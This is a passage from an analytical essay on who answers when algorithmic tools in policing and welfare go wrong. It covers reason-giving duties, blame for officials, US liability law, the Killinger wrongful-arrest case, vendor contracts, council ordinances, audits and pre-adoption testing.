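If all five premises are true, any reasons she gives are incomplete or inadequate. But the duty to give reasons varies. Under *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), an American agency must tell a welfare recipient why it proposes to stop her payments, whereas police generally don't have to explain why they began investigating someone. Where the duty exists, the second premise is sound, because without it a clerk could follow a score and then search the file for something to justify it. The third premise is false for British officials who decide on Universal Credit advances without seeing the model's score. The fifth is false for the Public Safety Assessment, whose points anyone can add up.

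The fourth premise is too strong. A police officer can rely on a breath test without knowing the chemistry, because laboratories have tested the device and the driver can challenge its result. Good evidence of reliability can therefore replace an explanation when the output measures a fact, but it is a poorer substitute when the official has to exercise discretion. A risk score is based on what happened with similar people, so it is not enough when the law requires the official to consider this person's circumstances. The argument works well against a clerk who cuts a disability budget because a secret, untested formula gives a lower figure, but not against every official who uses software she can't explain.

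Defenders of these tools reply that officials have never been able to fully explain their own intuitions. John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics often hold software to a higher standard than people. Psychological research supports the claim that people cannot fully explain their own decisions. In an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), 120 participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking participants to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

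A stated reason can be useful even if it doesn't fully reflect the official's thinking, because it gives the claimant something specific to disprove, which a bare score does not.

The reply is stronger on finding bias. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues point out in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that investigators can run an algorithm again with different inputs. For example, they could change a claimant's age from 60 to 40, leave everything else the same, and see whether the score falls. They can't run the same test on a caseworker, who would remember the first decision. But this advantage exists only if the agency saves the model and its inputs and lets someone independent run the test, so the advantage can't justify keeping them secret.

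Decision support also adds to an official's intuition, whereas the comparison holds only if software replaces it. A claimant may therefore have to contest both a score she can't test and the official's unstated reasons for trusting it in her case.

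## Who answers for a wrong decision

A claimant who wins her appeal gets her benefit back, but someone may still have to answer for the original mistake. Accountability here can mean that an official has to explain what she did and why, that others blame her or her employer disciplines her, or that someone has to pay for the harm or repair it.

These duties often fall on different people. After Robodebt, ministers and senior officials had to explain themselves to the Royal Commission, while taxpayers paid the compensation. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the service's code of conduct, but it could not punish those who had already left.

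| | Explaining | Blame or discipline | Paying or repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Gives her reasons in the file or under oath | Reprimand, dismissal or prosecution | Personal damages, which employers usually cover |
| Supervisor | Explains instructions and workloads | Reprimand, demotion or dismissal | Damages for a violation she ordered or joined |
| Agency | Explains why it chose the tool and how it tested it | Loss of trust, or of its head | Compensation and corrected records |
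| Vendor | Discloses tests and known faults | Lost contracts or a regulator's order | Damages or refunds, often capped by contract |
| Legislature | Answers in debates and inquiries | Lost elections | Money for victims and a changed law |

### Whether a human in the loop keeps someone accountable

Agencies often say that a human in the loop keeps someone accountable. If that means someone can fairly be blamed for a wrong decision, the claim depends on three premises.

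1. The official controlled the outcome, so a different choice by her would have changed it.
2. She could have known of the error.
3. She had a fair chance to act, with enough time and no penalty for doing so.

If any of these is false, the agency can name a person but has not shown that she was at fault. The other kinds of accountability require less. An official can owe an explanation for an honest mistake, and an agency can compensate the person it harmed without blaming anyone.

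Suppose a city's policy lets officers arrest trespassers based on a face match from an approved system. Nobody has told one of these officers how often the system makes mistakes, and as far as she knows it has always been right. The system gives a name for a man who carries no identification, and the photographs look to her like the same person. She arrests him, but his fingerprints show that he is someone else.

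The officer controlled the outcome, since she could have let the man go. But she had little chance of discovering the error, because even passport officers often fail to spot a lookalike chosen by software. Under the policy, the match was also enough for an arrest. She should explain the arrest, but it would be unfair to blame her for it. The chief who approved the system without asking for its error rate bears more responsibility, and the city should compensate the man.

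Now suppose that each match the same officer gets comes with a warning that it is only a lead. She knows that any match may be wrong, but she doesn't know that this one is. She has some reason to look further, so she deserves some of the blame, but the chief deserves more for keeping a policy that contradicts the warning.

If her training instead showed her the system picking lookalikes and had her practice confirming a suspect's identity, most of the blame is hers when she skips that step. A ten-minute video with a form to sign is not enough, because it would let the city blame her without making her any better at catching errors.

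Finally, suppose she had no warning or training, but the man shows her a valid driver's license with his photograph and a different name. She doesn't need to understand face recognition to see the conflict, so she is at fault if she ignores it without good reason to think the license is fake. The city may share the fault if it has had its officers rely on matches for years, since Spatola found that such reliance can make even obvious errors harder to notice.

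### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even if she had little control over what happened. This protects the system and those who built it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and coolant escaped, but a light on the control panel indicated only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and took much of the blame, although the panel had misled them.

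Elish's idea has some experimental support. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars when Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more. The study doesn't show that people would divide blame the same way between a caseworker and a risk score.

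Blame sometimes reaches senior officials. Robodebt had almost no front-line reviewers to blame, and the misconduct findings reached the top of the department. In the West Midlands, investigators are looking at both the former chief constable and the staff member who ran the AI searches. Both cases were national scandals that led to formal inquiries, which most wrongful arrests never get. Software can also protect an official from blame, as when a judge can point to its recommendation after a decision turns out badly.

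Elish's concern conflicts with the view that officials must answer for whatever they sign. The law gives the power of arrest to the officer, not her software, and she accepted the duties that come with that power. If not knowing how the tool works excused her, she would have a reason not to ask. The person she arrests also needs someone he can question.

These are good reasons to require an explanation from the official every time, and to blame her for not knowing what she could easily have found out, but they don't justify blaming her for an error she had no fair chance to catch. Elish doesn't claim that operators are never at fault, so the two views conflict mainly where an agency made checking difficult and then relied on her signature.

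### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a different test, largely with autonomous weapons in mind. Their paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two conditions for human control.

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
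- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and recognizes her own moral responsibility for its effects, so that others can trace an outcome back to her.

The "system" can include people and procedures as well as software. An arrest procedure satisfies tracking if convincing proof of identity would stop officers from jailing the wrong man. It satisfies tracing if, for example, the chief who approved the software knows how it fails and accepts responsibility for using it.

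Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. An official who clicks "confirm" all day might meet neither if her clicks don't respond to the facts and she doesn't understand the tool. This makes the test more demanding than a rule that only requires a human in the loop.

Applying it to public agencies is difficult because the people involved have different reasons. A casino wants to keep banned guests out, while police must also avoid arresting innocent people, and a system can respond well to the casino's aim without responding to the police's duty. Tracing also requires only one suitable person, so it can establish that somebody is responsible without settling how several people should share the blame or who should pay.

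### How US law divides liability between an officer and a city

Section 1983, a federal civil rights law, lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights. An officer can be personally liable unless she has qualified immunity. Under *Rosenbaum v. Washoe County* (2011), which applies to arrests in Nevada and other western states, an officer who makes an unlawful arrest is immune from damages if it was reasonably arguable that she had probable cause.

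Cities don't get qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) they are not liable merely because they employ the officer. An order in an unrelated lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order and Report and Recommendation*, lists what a plaintiff must allege against a local government:

1. He was deprived of a constitutional right.
2. The local government had a policy.
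3. The policy amounted to deliberate indifference to that right.
4. The policy was the "moving force" behind the violation.

A widespread custom can count as a policy even if nobody wrote it down. Under *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), a failure to train officers can also count if it shows deliberate indifference. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), the Supreme Court said that proving deliberate indifference ordinarily requires a pattern of similar violations. A city can also be liable after a single incident if the need for training was obvious, but courts seldom find cities liable on that basis.

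Under these two rules, if an officer made a reasonable mistake and no city policy caused it, neither the officer nor the city has to pay, and the person wrongly arrested bears the loss.

Even officers who lose in court seldom pay the damages themselves. *Police Indemnification* (Joanna Schwartz, 2014), a study of 81 American law enforcement agencies, found that officers personally paid about 0.02 percent of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases, and their employers paid nearly all the rest. The prospect of paying damages therefore gives an officer little reason to check a match, though the risk of discipline or publicity might.

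Other officials and agencies have different protections. Judges are almost always immune from damages for their rulings, so a defendant jailed because of a wrong risk score can appeal but usually can't get damages from the judge. People also can't use Section 1983 to get damages from a state agency. People wrongly accused by Michigan's MiDAS system sued in state court instead, and in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) Michigan's Supreme Court confirmed that they could seek damages under the state constitution.

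### Killinger v. Reno

On 17 September 2023, Jason Killinger, a long-haul truck driver for UPS, visited the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, during a break. According to *Complaint*, by his lawyer, Keyser-Cooper (2026), the casino's face recognition software matched him with a man the casino had barred months earlier for sleeping there. Security guards stopped Killinger and called the police.

The responding officer, Richard Jager, was new to the job. Killinger had a Nevada driver's license that met federal identity standards, and he says he also tried to show a UPS pay stub and his vehicle's registration. Jager rejected the license because the height on it was a couple of inches off, according to Biometric Update's *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance*. Jager told Killinger he might have a "doppelgänger", but that the software had reported a 100 percent match, according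 to body-camera video quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*.

Jager phoned his supervisor, Sergeant Carl DeSantis, about the conflict between the match and the documents. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that DeSantis told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could confirm his identity. Jager suspected that someone at the state's motor vehicle department had helped Killinger get a false license. Killinger spent about 11 hours in custody, part of it in handcuffs, before his fingerprints proved who he was, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1311* (2025).

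Following the supervisor's advice, the police used the arrest to get evidence they should have had before making it. The advice makes it harder to blame Jager alone, because he noticed the conflict and asked for help, and the person whose job was to correct him told him to go ahead.

An attorney in the city prosecutor's office could not confirm that Killinger was the barred man and referred the case to a detective, Monique Sheahan. She watched body-camera footage of the man who had received the original trespass notice and saw that he was not Killinger. She also found no evidence of a conspiracy at the motor vehicle department. She concluded that the arrest was wrongful, but someone ordered her not to write a report, according to court records described in Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. The order kept an explanation out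 of the police's own files.

Killinger first sued only Jager. At his deposition on 22 January 2026, Jager took full responsibility, according to Killinger's amended complaint. He testified that a face match needed corroboration and that he had none. This Is Reno (2026) reports that he also apologized and said he had received no training on face recognition. He said the department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses, and that he may have made hundreds of arrests based on them. The department had no policy on the technology. Jager has since attended a training session and says he would not make the same decision again.

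In late March 2026, federal judge Miranda Du let Killinger add the city as a defendant. Our Town Reno reports that she also said Jager had qualified immunity for the arrest itself, though he still faced claims of excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabricating evidence. Jager has explained the arrest and accepted blame for it, but the immunity means Killinger can't collect damages from him for it.

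Killinger's lawyers have asked Du to rule, without a jury trial, that the city is liable for the wrongful arrest. The motion was still pending in October 2026. The claim has good support on some of what a plaintiff must prove against a city. If Jager had no probable cause, the arrest violated the Fourth Amendment. His testimony is evidence of a custom, and the city's own attorneys described the casino's software as "so reliable" that officers asked the casino to help identify suspects.

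Deliberate indifference will be harder to prove. Kathryn Nance, a former police chief, said that training officers on the software was not essential. Her statement shows that the department had made a choice, but not that it knew innocent people were going to jail. Killinger is therefore looking for other victims. *Wrongly Arrested Peppermill Casino Guest Seeks Names of 168 Others* (Conneller, 2026) reports that Killinger wants the identities of 168 people whom the casino's software allegedly flagged. His lawyers say casino records show that nearly 1,000 people a year face charges initiated by casino employees. Neither number shows how many of these people were innocent.

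Witnesses also disagree about how often the software was wrong. The casino's security director put false positives at about 10 percent of alerts, while a former guard swore that they made up as many as half during his shifts. He said some had similarity scores of 100 percent. Neither figure is the share of arrests that were wrongful, because guards may have dismissed many false alerts before calling the police. The guard's account would strengthen the case against the city more if it showed that police knew about the errors.

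The city can also argue that its failure to train Jager did not cause the arrest, since any officer should know what a valid license means. Jager's statement that he would now act differently is evidence against this. A policing expert retained by Killinger says the arrest would have broken Nevada law even if Killinger had been the barred man. This opinion helps show that the arrest was unlawful, but it could weaken the claim that poor training in face recognition caused it.

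The casino, a private business with no power to book Killinger into jail, settled a separate lawsuit with him for an undisclosed sum. It is the only party known to have paid him so far.

A written policy might have changed who could be held liable. In Osorio's case, the judge denied the detective immunity partly because his department had warned him not to rely on a match alone. A city that adopts such a policy and trains its officers makes an arrest like this less likely, but it also makes the officer easier to sue and the city harder to sue. The city will usually pay the damages awarded against the officer anyway, so the policy affects who is blamed more than who pays.

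### When the match came from somebody else

Angela Lipps, the Tennessee woman jailed for thefts in North Dakota, has sued the city of Fargo and its detective over a facial recognition match that came from another department. In their answer to the suit, the city and the detective deny violating her rights and emphasize that other agencies ran the searches, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. They argue that any fault belongs to Lipps or to parties outside the city's control.

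The city also acknowledges that it had no written policy on face recognition and gave no training of its own. This is a weak excuse for an agency that acts on other agencies' matches. Although Fargo could not control West Fargo's software, it could decide what its detective had to check before asking for a warrant. The city says investigators also used other methods.

Robert Dillon is suing over his arrest in Florida. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the lead investigator was promoted to corporal in December 2024, about four months after the arrest. If the date is right, the arrest did not stop the investigator's career from advancing, but the promotion doesn't prove that his superiors approved of the investigation or had even reviewed it.

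### What vendors' contracts shift to agencies

Vendors' terms usually leave the agency responsible for the consequences of a wrong output. Clearview AI's disclaimer has described search results as "indicative and not definitive", with no guarantee of accuracy, and has required officers to verify any identity themselves. This advice is accurate, and officers who follow it will make fewer wrongful arrests. It also lets Clearview argue in its defense that an officer who relied on a match alone misused the product.

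Agencies pass similar warnings along. Police in Sparks, next to Reno, plan to attach a disclaimer to face search results stating that a comparison is not a positive identification, according to Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight*. A federal template recommends a similar disclaimer. Each warning shifts some responsibility to the person who receives it, which is fair only if that person can check the match.

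Under versions of Axon's Master Services and Purchasing Agreement, the company's total liability for a device "will not exceed the purchase price paid to Axon." For services, the limit is what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. The agency is also responsible for its own use of the products and for disputes with third parties over that use. If a department pays $60,000 a year for face searches under a similar services cap, and faulty software leads to a wrongful arrest that costs the city $300,000, the city can recover at most $60,000 from the vendor.

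Vendors have a reasonable argument for limiting their liability. They don't choose the blurred still that a detective uploads, and they can't make her call the suspect's employer. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That is usually the police when an arrest is made without corroboration, and the vendor when the problem is a hidden software fault or an inflated accuracy claim. A general cap on liability can protect the vendor even in those cases.

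A contract between a vendor and a city doesn't bind the person arrested, who never signed it, but he faces other obstacles if he sues the vendor. Section 1983 generally applies to a private company only if it acted together with the government or in its place. The vendor can also argue that the officer's independent decision caused the harm, so having an official check for errors can help protect the vendor from liability for them.

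No American court appears to have held a face recognition vendor liable for a wrongful arrest. In Killinger's case, even the name of the casino's software vendor was still not public in spring 2026.

In an early case, *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the makers of a risk score defeated a product liability claim. June Rodgers sued over the Public Safety Assessment after a man whom a New Jersey court had released before trial allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the assessment was not a "product" under the state's product liability law, because its developers did not distribute it commercially and it was not tangible property or anything similar. A company that sells its software could not argue that it doesn't distribute it commercially, so the ruling doesn't settle whether commercial vendors are liable. In Michigan, a federal judge let claimants pursue constitutional claims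 against contractors that had worked on MiDAS, but did not decide whether the contractors were liable.

Chrisanna Elser of Colorado is suing Flock Safety, which makes license plate cameras, along with two police officers and two towns. KUNC's *Denver woman sues police, Flock Safety after being falsely accused* (2026) reports that a sergeant cited her for stealing a $25 package because cameras had recorded her car in town that day. He refused to show her the video he relied on. She claims that Flock's system unlawfully tracks people's movements. The cameras had apparently recorded her car correctly, and the sergeant inferred that she was the thief, so a win against Flock would not establish that vendors must pay for false accusations.

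Regulators have acted against vendors on other grounds. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused IntelliVision, a face recognition company, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software was free of racial and gender bias. The company agreed to stop making unsupported claims but paid no fine. European data protection authorities have fined Clearview for collecting people's photographs, not for incorrect matches.

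The EU has gone further on software itself with a new product liability directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers only death, physical and medically recognized psychological injury, damaged property and lost data. A man who spends a night in a cell because of a false match, but suffers none of these, would still have to seek compensation from the police.

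## Checks at the level of the agency

Institutional oversight means checks on a system by the agency that uses it, an auditor, a legislature or the public. Damages and discipline come after a mistake has hurt somebody, but these checks can start before the system handles its first case. They also use information that no official has while deciding a single case.

In January 2026, British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, and held him for nearly ten hours after a face search wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect. Officers had compared the faces themselves before the arrest, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. The force later conceded that bias in the technology may have led to the arrest. An officer comparing two photographs can't tell whether the software errs more often with some ethnic groups,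 but a regulator can find out from the results of many searches. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, audited five forces and raised concerns about such differences in the algorithm used for retrospective searches.

An agency can also see how often a tool is wrong, which officials override it and for whom, and whether a series of odd cases comes from one faulty rule. It still needs clerks, because it can't see what a claimant said when asked about a strange payslip. Schmitz and Bryson argue that when nobody is accountable for an AI system's output, the cause is the way people designed the institution and the technology. If they are right, the agency's leaders can fix much of the problem.

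### Green's two stages

Green argues that human oversight often fails and makes bad tools look acceptable, and that agencies should have to show an algorithm is justified before adopting it for high-stakes decisions.

In the first stage, the agency writes a justification for using the algorithm. It checks whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning it would be unjust however accurate the algorithm was. If not, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To be trustworthy, an algorithm must be shown by tests to be accurate and fair at this particular task, and outsiders must be able to inspect its code and training data. The more harm an error would do, the stronger the tests have to be.

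| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only officials, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit | Officials alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only officials, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Green therefore accepts automation where a reliable program applies a clear rule, and warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. Bail decisions are harder to classify. Judges need little discretion if the law lets them consider only the risk of misconduct, but much more if they may also weigh a defendant's job and family.

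If officials will use the algorithm in making decisions, the agency must also show that they can carry out the expected checks. Green suggests laboratory experiments with laypeople, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with practitioners. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and may not use the tool until the public or an elected body approves. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which the council discusses a department's report at an open meeting and then votes. He proposes notice and comment for state and federal agencies. Under this American procedure, an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments and justifies the final version in light of them. This is a weaker check because the agency still makes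 the decision.

Under Green's proposal, agencies would not use a tool when nobody knows whether officials can oversee it. This could harm people the tool would have helped, such as the children in the child-protection experiment, who had 29 percent fewer injury-related hospitalizations in the group with the tool. But that experiment produced the kind of evidence Green wants, and those children benefited while the researchers collected it.

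### What council votes have achieved

Dozens of American cities and counties have tried a version of the second stage. According to NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, most of their ordinances require an impact report and a use policy for each new surveillance technology, and almost all require a vote by elected representatives. Several let residents sue over violations. Under the model wording in ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance Toolkit*, a council could approve a tool only if its benefits outweigh its costs and no less harmful alternative would work as well. The council would also have to find that the tool's uses will have no disparate impact on any group. Read literally, that last requirement would exclude almost any risk score, since even a calibrated score produces unequal error rates when groups have different base rates.

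Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances* reports that police in Somerville, next to Cambridge, withdrew requests to use license plate readers and BriefCam, a video analysis program, after the council pushed back. It also reports that the mere prospect of an ordinance ended a partnership between Cambridge police and Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras. The group campaigns for these laws and has chosen favorable examples, but the examples suggest that an ordinance can work without a vote, because a department that expects hard questions may drop its request.

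San Diego's ordinance came from anger over cameras on streetlights, but the council weakened it. Cities Today reports an exemption for officers on federal task forces and permission to use unapproved technology in emergencies. In January 2024, the council considered further exemptions for police databases and for software that analyzes data from sources it had already approved or exempted, according to KPBS (2024). The software exemption matters most for AI because many AI tools analyze data the police already have. With such an exemption, a council could approve a camera and never vote on face recognition added to it later.

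### Cost, expertise and capture

One fair objection to these ordinances is the work they create. According to City of San Diego documents, every existing technology needs a use policy, an impact report, a review by a privacy board and a council vote, followed by annual reports. At the minimum pace of one technology a month, a city with 100 of them would need more than eight years to review them all. City of San Francisco's *Surveillance Technology Report* (2025) criticizes that city's law for requiring the same process whatever the risk, and describes delays and gaps in oversight because no one had the job of monitoring compliance. As a remedy, it points to San Jose, where review and monitoring increase with the risk to privacy.

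Most councils also lack the expertise to judge an error rate. A national laboratory could test a product once for everyone, though each city would still have to check its own threshold, database and staff. Secrecy makes evaluation harder, and Lawfare recommends that cities do more to stop vendors from using nondisclosure agreements to shield their products from scrutiny. A council can refuse to approve a product it isn't allowed to examine.

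Capture is a more serious problem, because the department that wants the tool usually writes the report on it. An outside evaluator would help, and so would having the council set the passing standard before anyone sees the results. But neither would stop a council from approving a tool that most voters support even though it wrongly flags people mainly in one neighborhood. A vote therefore can't replace constitutional rights or a rule against disproportionately harming one group.

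### Impact assessments and audits

An impact assessment is an agency's own written account of what a tool could do to people. In Merseyside, England, one revealed some 300,000 custody photographs that were overdue for deletion. Concern about those photographs has led the police force there to hold off on adopting software that lets officers run a face search on someone they have stopped, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. An officer checking one match would have had no reason to ask whether the police should still have the photograph.

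But an agency can write an assessment that avoids the difficult questions. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), England's Court of Appeal found the force's assessment of live face recognition deficient. It also held that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The South Wales and London forces later commissioned the laboratory tests that Mansfield reported.

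Independent audits have a mixed record. In March 2019, the inspector general of the Los Angeles police reviewed LASER, a program that used a points system to list "chronic offenders", and found that officers had applied its criteria inconsistently. The department ended LASER the next month. In the same review, the inspector general could not determine PredPol's effect on crime, and the department kept that program for another year. Agencies find it harder to ignore an audit that identifies a specific fault than one that finds evidence is missing, unless someone has required that evidence in advance. The ICO's audits of the five British forces, published in August 2026, led to 107 recommendations, and it is too early to know how many the forces will carry out.

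### Trials and logs

The Anchorage police dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, but a trial that measures only time can't show how many errors are in the reports officers sign.

Trials on live cases also raise an ethical problem. In 2015, New Zealand's social development minister, Anne Tolley, stopped a planned study in which researchers would have scored newborn babies for their risk of abuse and then waited to see whether the predictions came true. Researchers in such a study need a rule for acting on urgent warnings, even though acting makes the predictions harder to assess.

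After adopting a system, an agency needs a log of what the system recommended, what officials did and how each case turned out. Allegheny County's records of the first two allowed researchers to discover that hotline workers were less likely to follow miscalculated scores. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's *Facial Recognition Model Policy* (2023) requires police to record the probe photo, any changes to it, a summary of the results and the best candidate. It doesn't explicitly require the full list of candidates or a note of whether the match proved correct, so a department could follow the policy without learning how often its matches were wrong. The policy also leaves the minimum accuracy blank for each department to fill in. Departments must have some policy before they use face recognition, but they don't have to adopt this one.

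Collecting figures doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. Green reports that Detroit's police data showed officers using face recognition almost exclusively on Black suspects, and that the chief admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Most of Detroit's residents are Black, which partly explains the first finding. The department kept using the software, and the strict limits on arrests came years later, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit.

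### A test to run before adoption

An agency could learn most of what it needs by comparing how officials alone, the system alone, and officials using the system decide the same cases. Suppose a benefits office picks 1,000 closed claims at random and has investigators establish the right answer in each. The system decides every claim, as do two officials, one without the system and one after seeing its recommendation. Each official decides half her claims with the system and half without, so that the most skilled people don't all end up in one group. Officials get no more time than on a normal day.

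The table shows three invented results, in errors per 1,000 claims.

| Officials alone | System alone | Both together | What the office should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 90 | 70 | Adopt the tool with review |
| 120 | 90 | 100 | Redesign the review, because overrides add errors |
| 80 | 120 | 100 | Reject the tool, because officials do better without it |

In the second case, the tool is still better than what the office has now. The office might automate the decision if it needs little discretion and the law allows automation. With 1,000 claims, a difference much smaller than 30 errors could be due to chance.

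The office also has to count each kind of error separately. Suppose officials alone wrongly refuse 30 claims and wrongly pay 90, while officials with the tool wrongly refuse 60 and wrongly pay 10. The tool cuts errors from 120 to 70. But if a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful payment, total harm rises from the equivalent of 180 wrongful payments to 190.

To measure how well officials catch mistakes, the evaluators add 200 claims with a planted error, in which the system recommends the wrong outcome and the file contains the evidence against it. Other officials decide the same claims without advice. If they get 85 percent right and the officials who see the bad advice get 50 percent right, the advice has misled officials in about 35 of every 100 such claims. The evaluators should give some of the planted errors a shared cause, such as averaged income, to see whether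 anybody reports a pattern.

A high catch rate is not enough, since officials who reject every recommendation would catch every error. Suppose 5 percent of recommendations are wrong and officials catch 60 percent of those. Review then leaves 39 errors per 1,000 claims if officials also override 2 percent of the correct recommendations, and 58 if they override 4 percent, compared with 50 without review.

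The office should publish its pass marks before the test. It should reject the tool if it doesn't reduce the harm officials do, or if it leaves any group of claimants clearly worse off. For planted errors, a sensible pass mark is that officials with the tool do at most 10 percentage points worse than officials without it. A very accurate tool might still be worth adopting if officials miss that mark, but the office could no longer present officials as a safeguard against the tool's errors.

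At 20 minutes a claim, the officials' part of the test takes 800 hours, as long as reviewing eight days of flags in an office that gets 300 a day. The investigators' work would cost more. A national agency could afford the test, but a small town would find that hard and could share one with similar towns.

The catch rate measured in a test with planted errors is likely to be too high, because officials who know that someone is watching will probably check more carefully than usual, and the planted errors may make them suspicious. The test also can't show how the same officials will perform after two years of relying on the tool, which is a reason to repeat it. For bail, a randomized trial like the one in Dane County is the better design, because nobody can establish the right answer for people who stay in jail.

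### Bans and the word "solely"

A legislature can also ban a tool regardless of how well it performs in tests. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling the person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places. It also does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

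In this ban, "solely" concerns what a prediction is based on, whereas in the GDPR it concerns whether a person took part in the decision. If a police force scores a teenager's risk of burglary from his age, address and family debts, an officer's signature doesn't change the basis of the score. But the force could argue that its software only supports a human assessment. As under the GDPR, an inspector would then have to tell real involvement from a formality, here by finding out whether the officer had made her own assessment from evidence of a crime before she saw the score. A dated note written before the score appeared would be much better evidence of that than her recollection.

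Past convictions are a difficult case because a conviction is a verifiable fact, but about an earlier crime. If adding a conviction to the profile were enough to escape the ban, the ban would cover very little. No court appears to have settled this.

American cities have longer experience with bans. San Francisco barred its police from using face recognition in 2019, and Santa Cruz, California, banned both face recognition and predictive policing in 2020. Douglas MacMillan of The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in cities with bans had asked other agencies to run searches for them. San Francisco police had done so at least five times and got no matches, and police in Austin, Texas, had received results from at least 13 searches.

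New Orleans banned face recognition in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. The Washington Post then found that officers had been getting live alerts from a private camera network, although the city's rules allowed only searches for particular suspects. The police paused the alerts in 2025. Virginia had a near-total ban on local police use of face recognition, but after a year replaced it with a law that permits such use under conditions.

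Bans that are sometimes broken can still sharply reduce use. San Francisco had five known searches in about five years, while one Ohio suburb of 15,000 people ran 1,377 in 2025. A ban also gives up any benefits the tool would have had, including solving crimes, so it is easiest to defend for uses that would be wrong even if the software made no errors.

### Chatbots that nobody approved

Council votes and procurement rules apply when an agency acquires a tool, so they don't cover an officer who opens a free chatbot on her phone. There may be no contract to review and no log to audit. Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing in One Post* notes that government employees use private tools to "get the job done", which makes it hard to separate government technology clearly from private technology. Police1's *Shadow AI risks in policing* (2026) warns police leaders of the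 risks to data security, legal cases and officers' credibility. Veritone, which sells AI to police, sponsored the article and has an interest in steering them toward approved products. Nobody seems to have reliable figures on how common the practice is.

A total ban on chatbots could push staff to use them on personal phones. An agency learns more by providing a chatbot that records each request and reviewing a sample of those records. But approving a chatbot doesn't mean approving every use of it. Derbyshire's police allowed Copilot for drafting and summarizing, and a detective there allegedly used AI to justify decisions. A rule has to name the permitted tasks as well as the chatbot. For instance, it could let officers use the chatbot to translate a leaflet but not to write the reasons for an arrest.

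### Who can stop a tool

A check is weak if nobody can act on a bad result. Essex Police suspended live face recognition in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias, then revised its procedures and said it was confident that operations could resume. The suspension shows that a police force can stop using a tool without a court order, but Essex Police also judged when the problem was solved.

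Chief officers will still decide which AI tools their forces use, and PoliceAI, Britain's new national body for police AI, can't make them stop using one. PoliceAI began work in April 2026 and launched in June, with £75 million over three years, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). The government's factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a laboratory that tests products on British police work, help with the cost of setting them up, and a public register of tools. PoliceAI is also to establish safeguards for Copilot in its first year, but it will not judge whether using a tool is ethical.

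This should ease the shortage of expertise, since the 43 forces no longer each need their own laboratory. But PoliceAI is also supposed to speed up adoption, which gives it a reason to be lenient. The factsheet describes tests of the models but no tests of how well officers catch the models' mistakes, which is the evidence Green wants.

A separate watchdog would have more power. On 4 November 2026, the government promised an independent body to monitor police use of biometrics, face recognition and similar technologies. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it would advise on standards, scrutinize forces and, in extreme cases, pursue enforcement that could end in a court injunction against using the technology, so it would need a judge's agreement to stop a force that refused. The body doesn't exist yet because the plan in the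 Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) needs legislation. Risk scores and drafted reports appear to fall outside its remit.

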